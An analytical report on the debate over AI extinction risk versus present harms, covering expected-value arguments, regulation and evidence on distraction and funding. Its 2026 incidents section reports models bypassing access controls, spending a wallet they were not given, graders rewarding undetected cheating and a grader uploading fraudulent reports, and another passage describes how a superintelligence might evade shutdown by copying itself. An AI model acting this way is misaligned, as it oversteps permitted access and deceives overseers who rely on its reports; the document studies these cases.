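Some of the disagreement is about facts. People differ enormously over how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, whether anyone would notice in time, and how much a law passed today could help. Two people with identical values will rank the risks differently if one puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and the other at one in a billion. The rest of the disagreement is about values: whether enough benefit to some people can justify wronging others, whether people who don't yet exist count, and whether a certain rescue is better than a small chance of a much larger one. Even if two people agree that the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, they may rank the risks differently if only one of them thinks that lives should be added up.

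### The expected-value argument

Effective altruists often compare problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to it, and tractability is how much of it extra resources would solve. In the most exact version of the test, they multiply the three:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

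The last factor measures neglectedness. An extra $1 million doubles the budget of a field that has $1 million but adds only 1 per cent to one that has $100 million. Extinction scores about as high as anything can on scale. It also scored high on neglectedness in the early 2010s, when few people worked on AI risk, but Coefficient Giving has since lowered that score by spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The case is weakest on tractability, because nobody knows how much of the danger a given programme removes.

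Suppose a government can fund only one of two policies. Policy A is certain to prevent 10,000 deaths, perhaps by correcting faulty medical software. Policy B lowers the probability that AI kills all 8 billion people alive by r. The expected number of deaths that Policy B prevents is r × 8 billion, so it prevents more deaths in expectation than Policy A only if r is greater than 10,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 1 in 800,000.

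| Value of r | Expected deaths Policy B prevents | Better policy on expected deaths | Policy B's total if 800 billion future people also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | B | 80.8 million |
| 1 in 800,000 | 10,000 | Equal | 1.01 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | A | 80,800 |

The value r is how much Policy B reduces the probability of extinction, not the probability itself. It equals the original probability multiplied by the share of it that the policy removes. If the original probability is 1 per cent and Policy B removes a hundredth of it, r is 1 in 10,000. If the original probability is 1 in 100,000 and Policy B removes the same share, r is 1 in 10 million and Policy A is better by a wide margin.

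Nobody can measure r, because that would require comparing extinction rates across many worlds that adopted the policy and many that did not. Forecasters can only make reasoned guesses, and informed people could defend guesses at either end of the table, which differ by a factor of a thousand.

The first three columns count only people alive now, so they do not depend on longtermism. If r is 1 in 10,000, someone who cares nothing for the distant future should still choose Policy B on expected deaths. Longtermism also counts people who would live later. The last column assumes, for illustration, that there would be 800 billion of them and that Policy A would not affect their number. Policy B is then the better choice at any r above about 1 in 81 million. As the assumed number rises into the trillions, the required r shrinks until hardly any policy that helps only people alive now can compete.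 Counting future people this way assumes that a person never coming to exist is a loss comparable to a death, which many people reject.

Even without future people, the calculation includes a judgement about gambling. If r is 1 in 10,000, there is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that Policy B makes no difference to whether humanity survives. By expected value, this gamble is worth the same as saving 800,000 people for certain. Someone could accept every number in the table and still prefer to save 10,000 people for certain, and no further evidence about AI would prove that preference wrong.

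### How small a risk deserves action?

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. His argument starts by comparing the harm done by different mistakes. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent person. Wrongly dismissing a real risk of extinction would be far worse than investigating an imaginary one, so Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the risk aside.

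Price uses transport safety to show how low the acceptable risk from AI should be. NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 Space Shuttle launches, while engineers at the agency thought the true figure was about 1 in 100. Seven people died when the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this as a very crude upper limit for an AI that could threaten humanity.

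The aviation figure is a risk per flight, but Price does not specify whether the AI figure applies to each model, each year or the whole technology. If each of 1,000 models carried a 1-in-10-million risk, the combined risk would be about 1 in 10,000.

A small probability may be enough to make a risk worth attention, but it doesn't make that risk the top priority. In the invented example, a policy that eliminated a 1-in-10-million risk of extinction would prevent 800 expected deaths, far fewer than Policy A. Price has a good answer to people who refuse to discuss extinction, but offers less help to a finance minister who already takes it seriously and wants to know how much to spend on it.

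Price also discusses an objection known as Pascal's mugging: if tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are huge, anyone can block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the danger as a whole, but a policy may change its probability by only a tiny amount. The objection therefore still applies to weak or untested policies, even for someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely.

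### Why the ethics camp rejects the sum

Many people in the ethics camp would accept the arithmetic but deny that it should decide the matter. Müller and Spielkamp explain why in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group that investigates automated decisions. They accept that future people matter and that AI has long-term risks, but they object to the method that effective altruists and longtermists use to compare those risks with others.

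Their case rests partly on distrust of guessed probabilities. Expected-value calculations work best with observed frequencies, such as those of coin flips. The figures for advanced AI come from asking experts about something that has never happened. Müller and Spielkamp mention an estimate of about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which came with strong warnings about its uncertainty. Those warnings are left out when someone multiplies the figure by the world's 8 billion people. If the danger were 5 per cent, Policy B would need to remove only one forty-thousandth of it to beat Policy A, but no expert can tell whether a particular licensing law would remove that much.

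This is a strong reason not to trust the ranking, but it doesn't provide a different one, and a government with a limited budget still has to choose. If it wants to prevent as many deaths as possible and spends everything on Policy A, it is acting as if r were below 1.25 in a million. Price similarly points out that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that people who manage risks often have to work with rough expert judgement.

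Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that formal methods favour dangers with short causal chains, though they admit that establishing this bias would take empirical research. They sketch a longer chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with threats to its survival. They consider this form of accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up to a catastrophe, about as plausible as the usual story of a rogue AI.

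Objections based on rights are different, because better estimates would not resolve them. In an expected-value calculation, enough benefit to some people can outweigh any harm to others, but many moral philosophers and human-rights lawyers think rights limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a benefit. Suppose scoring Dutch benefit applicants by citizenship had recovered enough money from fraud to outweigh the harm from wrongful accusations. Someone who only added up gains and losses might have kept the risk model, while anyone who believed in a right against discrimination would still have scrapped it.

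This clearly applies if Policy B itself violates rights, for example by putting everyone who owns powerful chips under secret surveillance. It applies less clearly if the government is only deciding how to spend money, since funding safety research violates nobody's rights. But governments and companies themselves inflict much of the harm that concerns the ethics camp. The Dutch tax authority had a duty to stop discriminating against parents, and it could not have excused itself by arguing that spending the money elsewhere would prevent more expected deaths.

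Expected value counts each death equally, but the camp's concern with justice may lead it to give more weight to harm that falls on people who are already badly off, especially if others profit from it. This extra weight alone seldom reverses the result in the example. If each death that Policy A prevents counted ten times as much, Policy B would still have the higher expected value whenever r was above 1 in 80,000. Poor people would also die in an extinction, and they have little say over whether companies build the systems that might cause it. Justice is therefore a stronger reason to include the people at risk in the decision than to weight deaths differently.

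The table shows that counting only the present population puts Policy B first if r is large and can put Policy A first if r is small. Müller and Spielkamp therefore overstate their case when they attribute the whole ranking to longtermist mathematics. They describe sums over almost infinite future generations and conclude that such a framework will always override concern for the present. They are more convincing about what they call the illusion of neutrality. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, so putting it first can look like common sense, when it may also depend on a contested view that losses of dignity and liberty should be measured on the same scale as numbers of deaths.

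### Proportionality and the burden of proof

Lawyers and officials in the regulatory camp are more used to judging one measure at a time than to ranking the world's problems. European courts often do this with a proportionality test. They ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it would help achieve it, whether a less restrictive measure would work as well, and whether the burden on people is too heavy for the benefit. The court in The Hague that ruled against the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law behind the system did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's right to privacy.

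The proportionality test lets officials act when r is unknown. Requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents costs little and restricts few people's freedom, so weak evidence of danger can justify it. A worldwide ban on large training runs would need much stronger evidence. A regulator can match a rule's severity to the strength of the evidence and tighten the rule as the evidence of danger grows. But this approach works only if people can learn from a mild rule's failure, which they could not do after human extinction. The existential-risk camp therefore wants strict rules earlier than proportionality would normally allow.

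The burden of proof also varies within the law. A prosecutor has to prove guilt, but a company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show that it is safe and effective. Miotti and Wasil propose making developers prove safety before training, which would move advanced AI from something like the rule for prosecutors to something like the rule for medicines. Price's argument about the harm mistakes can do supports this change for systems that really could kill everyone, but it does not help a regulator identify those systems.

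The precautionary principle in European Union law takes a middle position on uncertain dangers. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, which the authorities feared would make bacteria resistant to human medicines. The manufacturer, Pfizer, argued that the evidence was too weak. The court held that the authorities could act before the danger had fully shown itself, but that they needed a scientific assessment that made it plausible, not a purely hypothetical risk. The theoretical case for loss of control over AI would have had trouble meeting this standard ten years ago. Experiments and recorded incidents matter under it, even if they fall far short of proof.

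These methods are less distinct than their labels. US agencies routinely compare the cost of a safety rule with the number of deaths they expect it to prevent, which is an expected-value calculation. The agencies usually have accident records to work from, and a court can make them defend their figures.

### Would there be a warning?

All these approaches are affected by a factual dispute over whether humanity will get clear warnings before an AI catastrophe and have time to respond. If it will, it can safely deal with present harms first. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. The four researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, did not rule out extinction by AI, but argued that it was too unlikely to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, partly because people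 could step in at several points along any path to it.

Their argument begins with AI's dependence on people, who mine the metals, build the chip factories and power stations, lay the cables and construct the data centres. A superintelligent system, one better than people at almost any mental task, would presumably know this and try to preserve humanity, which would be as essential to it as oxygen-producing plants are to people. It could do without people only if the whole supply chain ran automatically. Robotics was advancing much more slowly than software, so full automation would take a long time, and people could reconsider at each major step. An AI could also kill many people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build such weapons and hand over control, and the public could try to stop them.

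Richards and colleagues compared the case for giving extinction priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs any finite harm. The comparison fits versions of longtermism that assume an unlimited future, but not a calculation that counts only 8 billion people. They also pointed out that society spends relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes because these are improbable. But astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth by counting craters and tracking objects in space, and nobody has comparable evidence for estimating the risk from AI.

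Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the checkpoint argument as a set of premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to this argument, a dangerous superintelligence could arise only after people had passed several checkpoints: building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the economy, giving it access to terrible weapons, and failing to shut it down. People would therefore be able to prevent the catastrophe, because they can intervene at each checkpoint. One of the seven philosophers and social scientists who wrote the paper worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter.

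They rejected every checkpoint that comes after the system exists. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, and break into military networks without permission. It would expect an attempt to switch it off and could copy itself elsewhere beforehand. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos.

Swoboda and colleagues thought it more promising to intervene in the decision whether to build such a system. For that to work, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to build it, and both are doubtful. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and tools for explaining how a model works can give convincing but false answers. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down danger. No leading laboratory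 joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023, when the profits at stake were much smaller than they are now.

Their reply is most convincing for an extremely capable system, partly because of how they define one. A superintelligence that outperforms people at planning, persuasion and hacking can escape most obstacles that people put in its way. A system that is only somewhat better than people at some of these tasks might still need human help and make mistakes that people notice. Richards and colleagues are more convincing about this kind of system, but they rely too much on its dependence on people to protect them, since people depend on forests and still cut them down. They also say little about what would happen if a system persuaded people to help it, beyond recommending better public education about AI and tools against manipulation.

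A related argument is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness and greed, so reducing those failings is enough. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this would reduce many serious risks. They object that someone still has to study the worst scenarios to find out which failings matter most, and that people may get only one chance with a superintelligence. The camps differ fairly little in practice here, because almost any plan would include better testing, honest reporting and accountable management. They disagree about whether these measures are enough.

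### What happened in 2026

Incidents in 2026 gave the first substantial evidence of whether companies notice when their own systems misbehave. After one of its models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI set up a public page for such cases, which listed 19 by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The earliest happened in January and the latest on 6 October. Most dated from May or June, and months passed before OpenAI found them or made them public.

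In one case in June, an internal model tried to get hospital bed data from a government website, which blocked its request. The model bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records, although doubts about whether this was ethical appeared repeatedly in its written reasoning. On 26 June, another model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task, having reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out in September.

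The supervision was also unreliable. A second AI model graded the hospital-data task and did not consistently flag the misconduct. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio, who explains the Hugging Face hack by saying that automated graders had probably rewarded cheating they did not detect, making further cheating more likely. In the October case, an AI grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading and extended its monitoring.

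Anthropic had similar trouble with its model Claude Mythos 5, which took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The testers had asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, deliberately given it internet access, and run it without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

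Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of those four cases. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude itself to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no others as serious. Nine incidents in 43 runs and four in 481 million transcripts give very different impressions of how often models misbehave, but neither is a general rate. The institute's runs were all hacking tests with an open internet connection, while most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do such damage. Anyone estimating the probability of catastrophe from these incidents has to decide which situations to count and then guess how the results carry over to stronger models.

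People also disagreed about what had gone wrong. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said some of the hacking was best understood as a result of the configuration mistake, not evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, according to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that attacks a real company because it mistakes it for part of a game makes a different error from one that correctly identifies the target as real, but the company is attacked either way.

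METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gave the most useful outside judgement of the larger danger. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was also low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but removed nothing.

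A low risk rating can give some assurance about a model's successors if it rests on the developer's ability to control the model, but not if it rests on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe. Models are also improving quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal security blog, notes that Anthropic had raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

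Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges several ways the rating could be wrong. Models might have hidden abilities, those abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report's main claims grade the dangers in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which are too imprecise to show whether a policy's r is nearer to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million.

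The incidents weaken the confident form of the checkpoint argument, in which people would notice a dangerous system and turn it off. OpenAI took months to notice them, even though the models were far from superintelligent and had left a written record of their reasoning. But the companies did eventually find these cases and change their procedures, and the published accounts show no sign that the models prevented them from doing so. The evidence therefore supports the claim that models will sometimes break rules to finish a task and that overseers will sometimes miss it. It does not settle whether a more capable model would pursue an aim of its own against determined opposition, whether it could win, or whether the result would be extinction rather than a smaller disaster. It also does not measure how much any particular law would reduce the danger, which the choice between Policy A and Policy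 B depends on.

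## Does concern about extinction draw attention and money from present harms?

The choice between Policy A and Policy B assumed a government that could afford only one of them. Many people in the ethics camp think the real debate involves a similar trade-off, in which time and money spent on extinction are unavailable for tackling bias, surveillance and labour abuse. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to extinction risk reduces attention or resources for present harms. It doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely, since someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent could accept the hypothesis and still think the reduction is justified.

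Critics often claimed in 2023 that concern about extinction draws attention and money from present harms, and they still do. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. *AI and the falling sky*, an academic paper, argues that headline-grabbing talk of extinction pushes aside current harms and the question of who will share in AI's benefits. It also warns of a conflict of interest when technology leaders lead public debates on ethics.

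Technology companies have used the distraction hypothesis too. Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among its advocates. Meta was releasing open-weight models that some of the existential-risk camp wanted to restrict, so it had its own reasons to prefer that governments focus on other issues. A company can gain from talk of extinction or from dismissing it, depending on what it sells.

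"Distraction" can mean at least three things: that ordinary people worry less about present harms once they have heard about extinction, that journalists and politicians give those harms less attention, or that donors give less money to address them. Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, the public may care mainly about bias while the government spends its time on rogue AI.

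### How distraction would work

Richards and colleagues gave one of the few explicit accounts of how concern about extinction could draw attention and money from present harms. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only some dangers, and funders have to choose between projects. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a small shift in focus can spread. Richards and colleagues concluded that making extinction a global priority would necessarily draw effort away from privacy, cybersecurity, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They acknowledged that talk of rogue AI could attract policymakers to AI safety in general, but worried that such an emotive subject might backfire.

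Lawmakers' attention is scarce. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines industry influence on the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The subcommittee heard 21 people in about 15 hours. Giving a seat to the head of an AI company leaves one fewer for people such as tenants' organisers or data labellers.

Even when attention and money are scarce, concern about extinction doesn't necessarily take them from present harms. An hour spent on extinction might replace an hour on biased hiring software, or an hour on something unrelated, such as patents. It might also lead to more time on AI, because people who worry about a technology may look harder at everything it does. Something like this may have happened in Brussels in 2023. After the pause letter, a group of members of the European Parliament who were sceptical of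 its extinction fears wrote their own letter, and the episode may have sped up work on the AI Act.

A little survey evidence suggests that concern about one AI problem raises support for action on another. A participant in a course on AI safety surveyed 82 people and found that those more concerned about safety also tended to be more concerned about bias (correlation 0.28). People who answered questions about safety first gave more support to policies against bias (coefficient 0.23), but asking about bias first had no significant effect on support for safety policies. With only 82 respondents, the true correlation could be from about 0.07 to 0.47, so the survey is useful mainly as a reason to run a larger one.

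### What extinction headlines do to their readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports much larger experiments. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online studies with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the studies by filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

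Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would respond to differences in content rather than tone.

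Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. The three main questions were whether AI was capable of causing the outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability. They came to suspect that answers to that question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about these separately in Study 2 and about all three in Study 3.

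The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings. Each figure in brackets is a P-value, the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values upwards because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
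| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

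The headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they raised it a little. Immediate harms also had much higher ratings to begin with. In Study 3, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 was highly significant before adjustment and narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 afterwards. It also makes intuitive sense, since biased hiring software may seem a smaller matter to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. If Hoes and Gilardi had stopped there, critics could fairly have cited the study as tentative support for the distraction hypothesis.

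The larger Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. Its estimate was slightly positive, with a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a true drop of 0.42 looks unlikely but a small one remains possible. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. In Study 3, all the participants were American and rated every statement. Either difference might explain why the results differed, or the first result might have been chance.

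The impact question may also have been a poor measure. Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about the same, which is strange if they were comparing human extinction with misinformation. Perhaps many rated anything serious near the top of the scale, making it hard to detect a change in how they ranked the two.

The claim in Hoes and Gilardi's title that the narratives "do not distract" is a little stronger than their results support. They tested five headlines, which participants read once, just before answering the questions. By 2024 even the control group had seen a year of news about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of slightly more exposure. Participants also rated each concern separately, so they could be very worried about everything, whereas a finance ministry has to divide a limited budget. Still, three studies of this size would probably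 have found a large effect on individual concern if there was one, so the claim that extinction talk makes the public care much less about present harms is probably false.

### What reaches the political agenda

Surveys of individuals do not measure how much attention the media or parliaments give to each risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which classified the AI risks in news coverage from six regions, found that existential risks had their largest share in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0 per cent. In a typical breakdown, societal risks had 50.9 per cent, legal and rights-related risks 32.9 per cent and existential risks 6.7 per cent. These shares overlap, so with the smaller categories they total more than 100 per cent. The findings do not support the common impression that much of the media attention since ChatGPT has focused on long-term risks and extinction.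 *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, describes the coverage that way.

A small share of the news can still have a large influence if the right people read it. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament, as *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) also records. Few campaigners against biased welfare software have been quoted in such a speech.

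In 2023, Erich Grunewald made the first systematic attempt to check whether concern about extinction was drawing political attention from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite his analysis in their own case against the distraction hypothesis. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the existential-risk camp than to the ethics camp, looked at what had happened since extinction became news that spring. The main US policy was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic dangers. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League called it "quite comprehensive", though she had herself warned that talk of hypothetical harms shifts resources and legislative attention. Members of Congress also introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and transparency in the same months.

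Grunewald then used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate whether interest in existential risk had reduced interest in the ethics camp and its subjects. For most topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. An increase of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk was associated with increases of 0.4 standard deviations in searches for Emily Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, and with decreases of 0.3 for copyright and 0.1 for "AI ethics". Several critics, including Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster during or after the wave of extinction coverage than before it.

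These estimates assume, implausibly, that nothing except general interest in AI drives searches for existential risk and the other topic at the same time. When Bender and Gebru answered the pause letter, readers of a single news story looked up both the letter and its critics. Grunewald admitted that the model was inaccurate and the evidence weak. Searches and follower counts are also a flawed measure of attention to present harms. Reporters who wanted somebody to dispute the extinction claims called Bender, and the resulting fame did not necessarily help exploited data labellers.

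Swoboda and colleagues broke the hypothesis that extinction talk distracts from present harms into four supposed effects: more hype and investment, executives who dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who legislate for future systems. They asked whether each effect occurs, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

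Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of the four claims. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT more simply explained both the investment and the concern about extinction. Executives are prominent in policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down the dangers of their products. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The researchers conceded that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing bias and abuse from training data might do nothing to prevent loss of control.

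However, they apply a stricter standard to the critics than to themselves. They want proof of causation for each harmful effect, yet they rely on Grunewald's data to suggest that concern about extinction can increase attention to other risks. Their paper and Grunewald's analysis are therefore not independent evidence on this point.

The critics' best reply is that institutions set agendas, whatever the public thinks. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the "abstract and mainly hypothetical issues" that occupy some of the most influential international AI initiatives. It attributes the gap to powerful private interests and geopolitical priorities.

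At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers had explained beforehand that they did not mean to belittle bias or misinformation, but thought that national governments and existing international processes could deal with them better. There is some sense in this, since international summits usually focus on problems that most need international cooperation. But the Dutch benefits scandal showed how badly a national government can handle bias, so some campaigners had good reason to find the explanation unsatisfying.

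A narrow agenda shows distraction only if the same governments would otherwise have discussed present harms, and the UK might well have held no AI summit without the fear of catastrophe. The agenda's effects may still grow over time, because institutions outlast the events that produce them. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and later removed bias from the institute's remit, though it presented that change as a turn towards national security. A better test would follow the same committees and agencies for several years and record what they dropped as they took on catastrophic risk.

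On the evidence so far, the claim that concern about extinction pushes present harms off the agenda is mostly wrong for national lawmaking in the United States, where politicians proposed rules for present harms throughout the period. The claim has more force for the summits and institutes that governments created with catastrophe in mind. Present harms had a minor place in those from the start, which is a disadvantage even if no attention was diverted from them.

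### Where the money goes

The gap in philanthropic funding is easier to establish. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models, received more than $70 million for two years.

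Other donors are expanding too. Manifund, a charity-funding platform, lists 13 funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) for people seeking grants. The bulletin's figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. These totals are rough because many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice when funders give through one another. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the expected total, but by 1 November it had not published a list of the grants it was finalising in June.

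The largest recent commitment on the other side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, Mozilla and Omidyar. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced it in October 2025. The $500 million covers five years, an average of $100 million a year, and includes grants that the members make separately. In May 2026 the coalition announced its first grants from a shared fund, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). AI Now and DAIR received $500,000 each, and $10 million of the total was set aside for an open call. Humanity AI (2026) opened that call in September to community-led projects in education, work and culture.

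European sums are smaller still. The European AI & Society Fund raised €10 million in 18 months, according to its announcement *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Since 2020 it has awarded €13.6 million to groups in 27 countries, and many of these groups campaign against discrimination and biometric surveillance.

| Funder | Main concern | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Catastrophic risk from AI | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
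| OpenAI Foundation | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, young people | None | $250 million expected |
| Longview Philanthropy | Catastrophic risk from AI | $60 million | $200 million expected |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly extinction risk from AI | $35 million | $64 million |
| Humanity AI | Democracy, education, culture, work, security | $500 million pledged over five years | Over $18 million in shared grants announced |

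AlgorithmWatch complains that longtermist views of AI "receive outsized resources", and these figures support the complaint. The funders on Manifund's list expect to give about 18 times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI's yearly average. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was 320 times the size of the one to DAIR. The comparison is imperfect because Humanity AI also funds journalism and school projects, and some safety money goes to work on fraud-proof or honest models that would help people now. Neither side's figures include governments, universities or most foundations' separate giving. Correcting for all this could not plausibly close the gap.

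However, a funding gap could exist even if no money was diverted. To show that funding for extinction risk reduces funding for work on present harms, we would need to know where the money would have gone otherwise. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have long supported global health and farm animal welfare. If AI safety took money from anything, it was more likely from those causes than from DAIR, and Coefficient Giving says it is increasing its spending on both causes.

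The ethics camp's funders don't seem to have withdrawn either. Grunewald found that in August 2023, after the extinction headlines, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations can take months to change what they fund, so the 2023 grants are weak evidence on their own. Humanity AI's later pledge is better evidence, because Ford and MacArthur both joined it after extinction had been in the news for more than two years.

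Some donors fund both kinds of work. The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, has also given $450,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists discuss how to reduce AI risks (Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the grants). In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in funding, including $8 million for a separate "Fairness" track.

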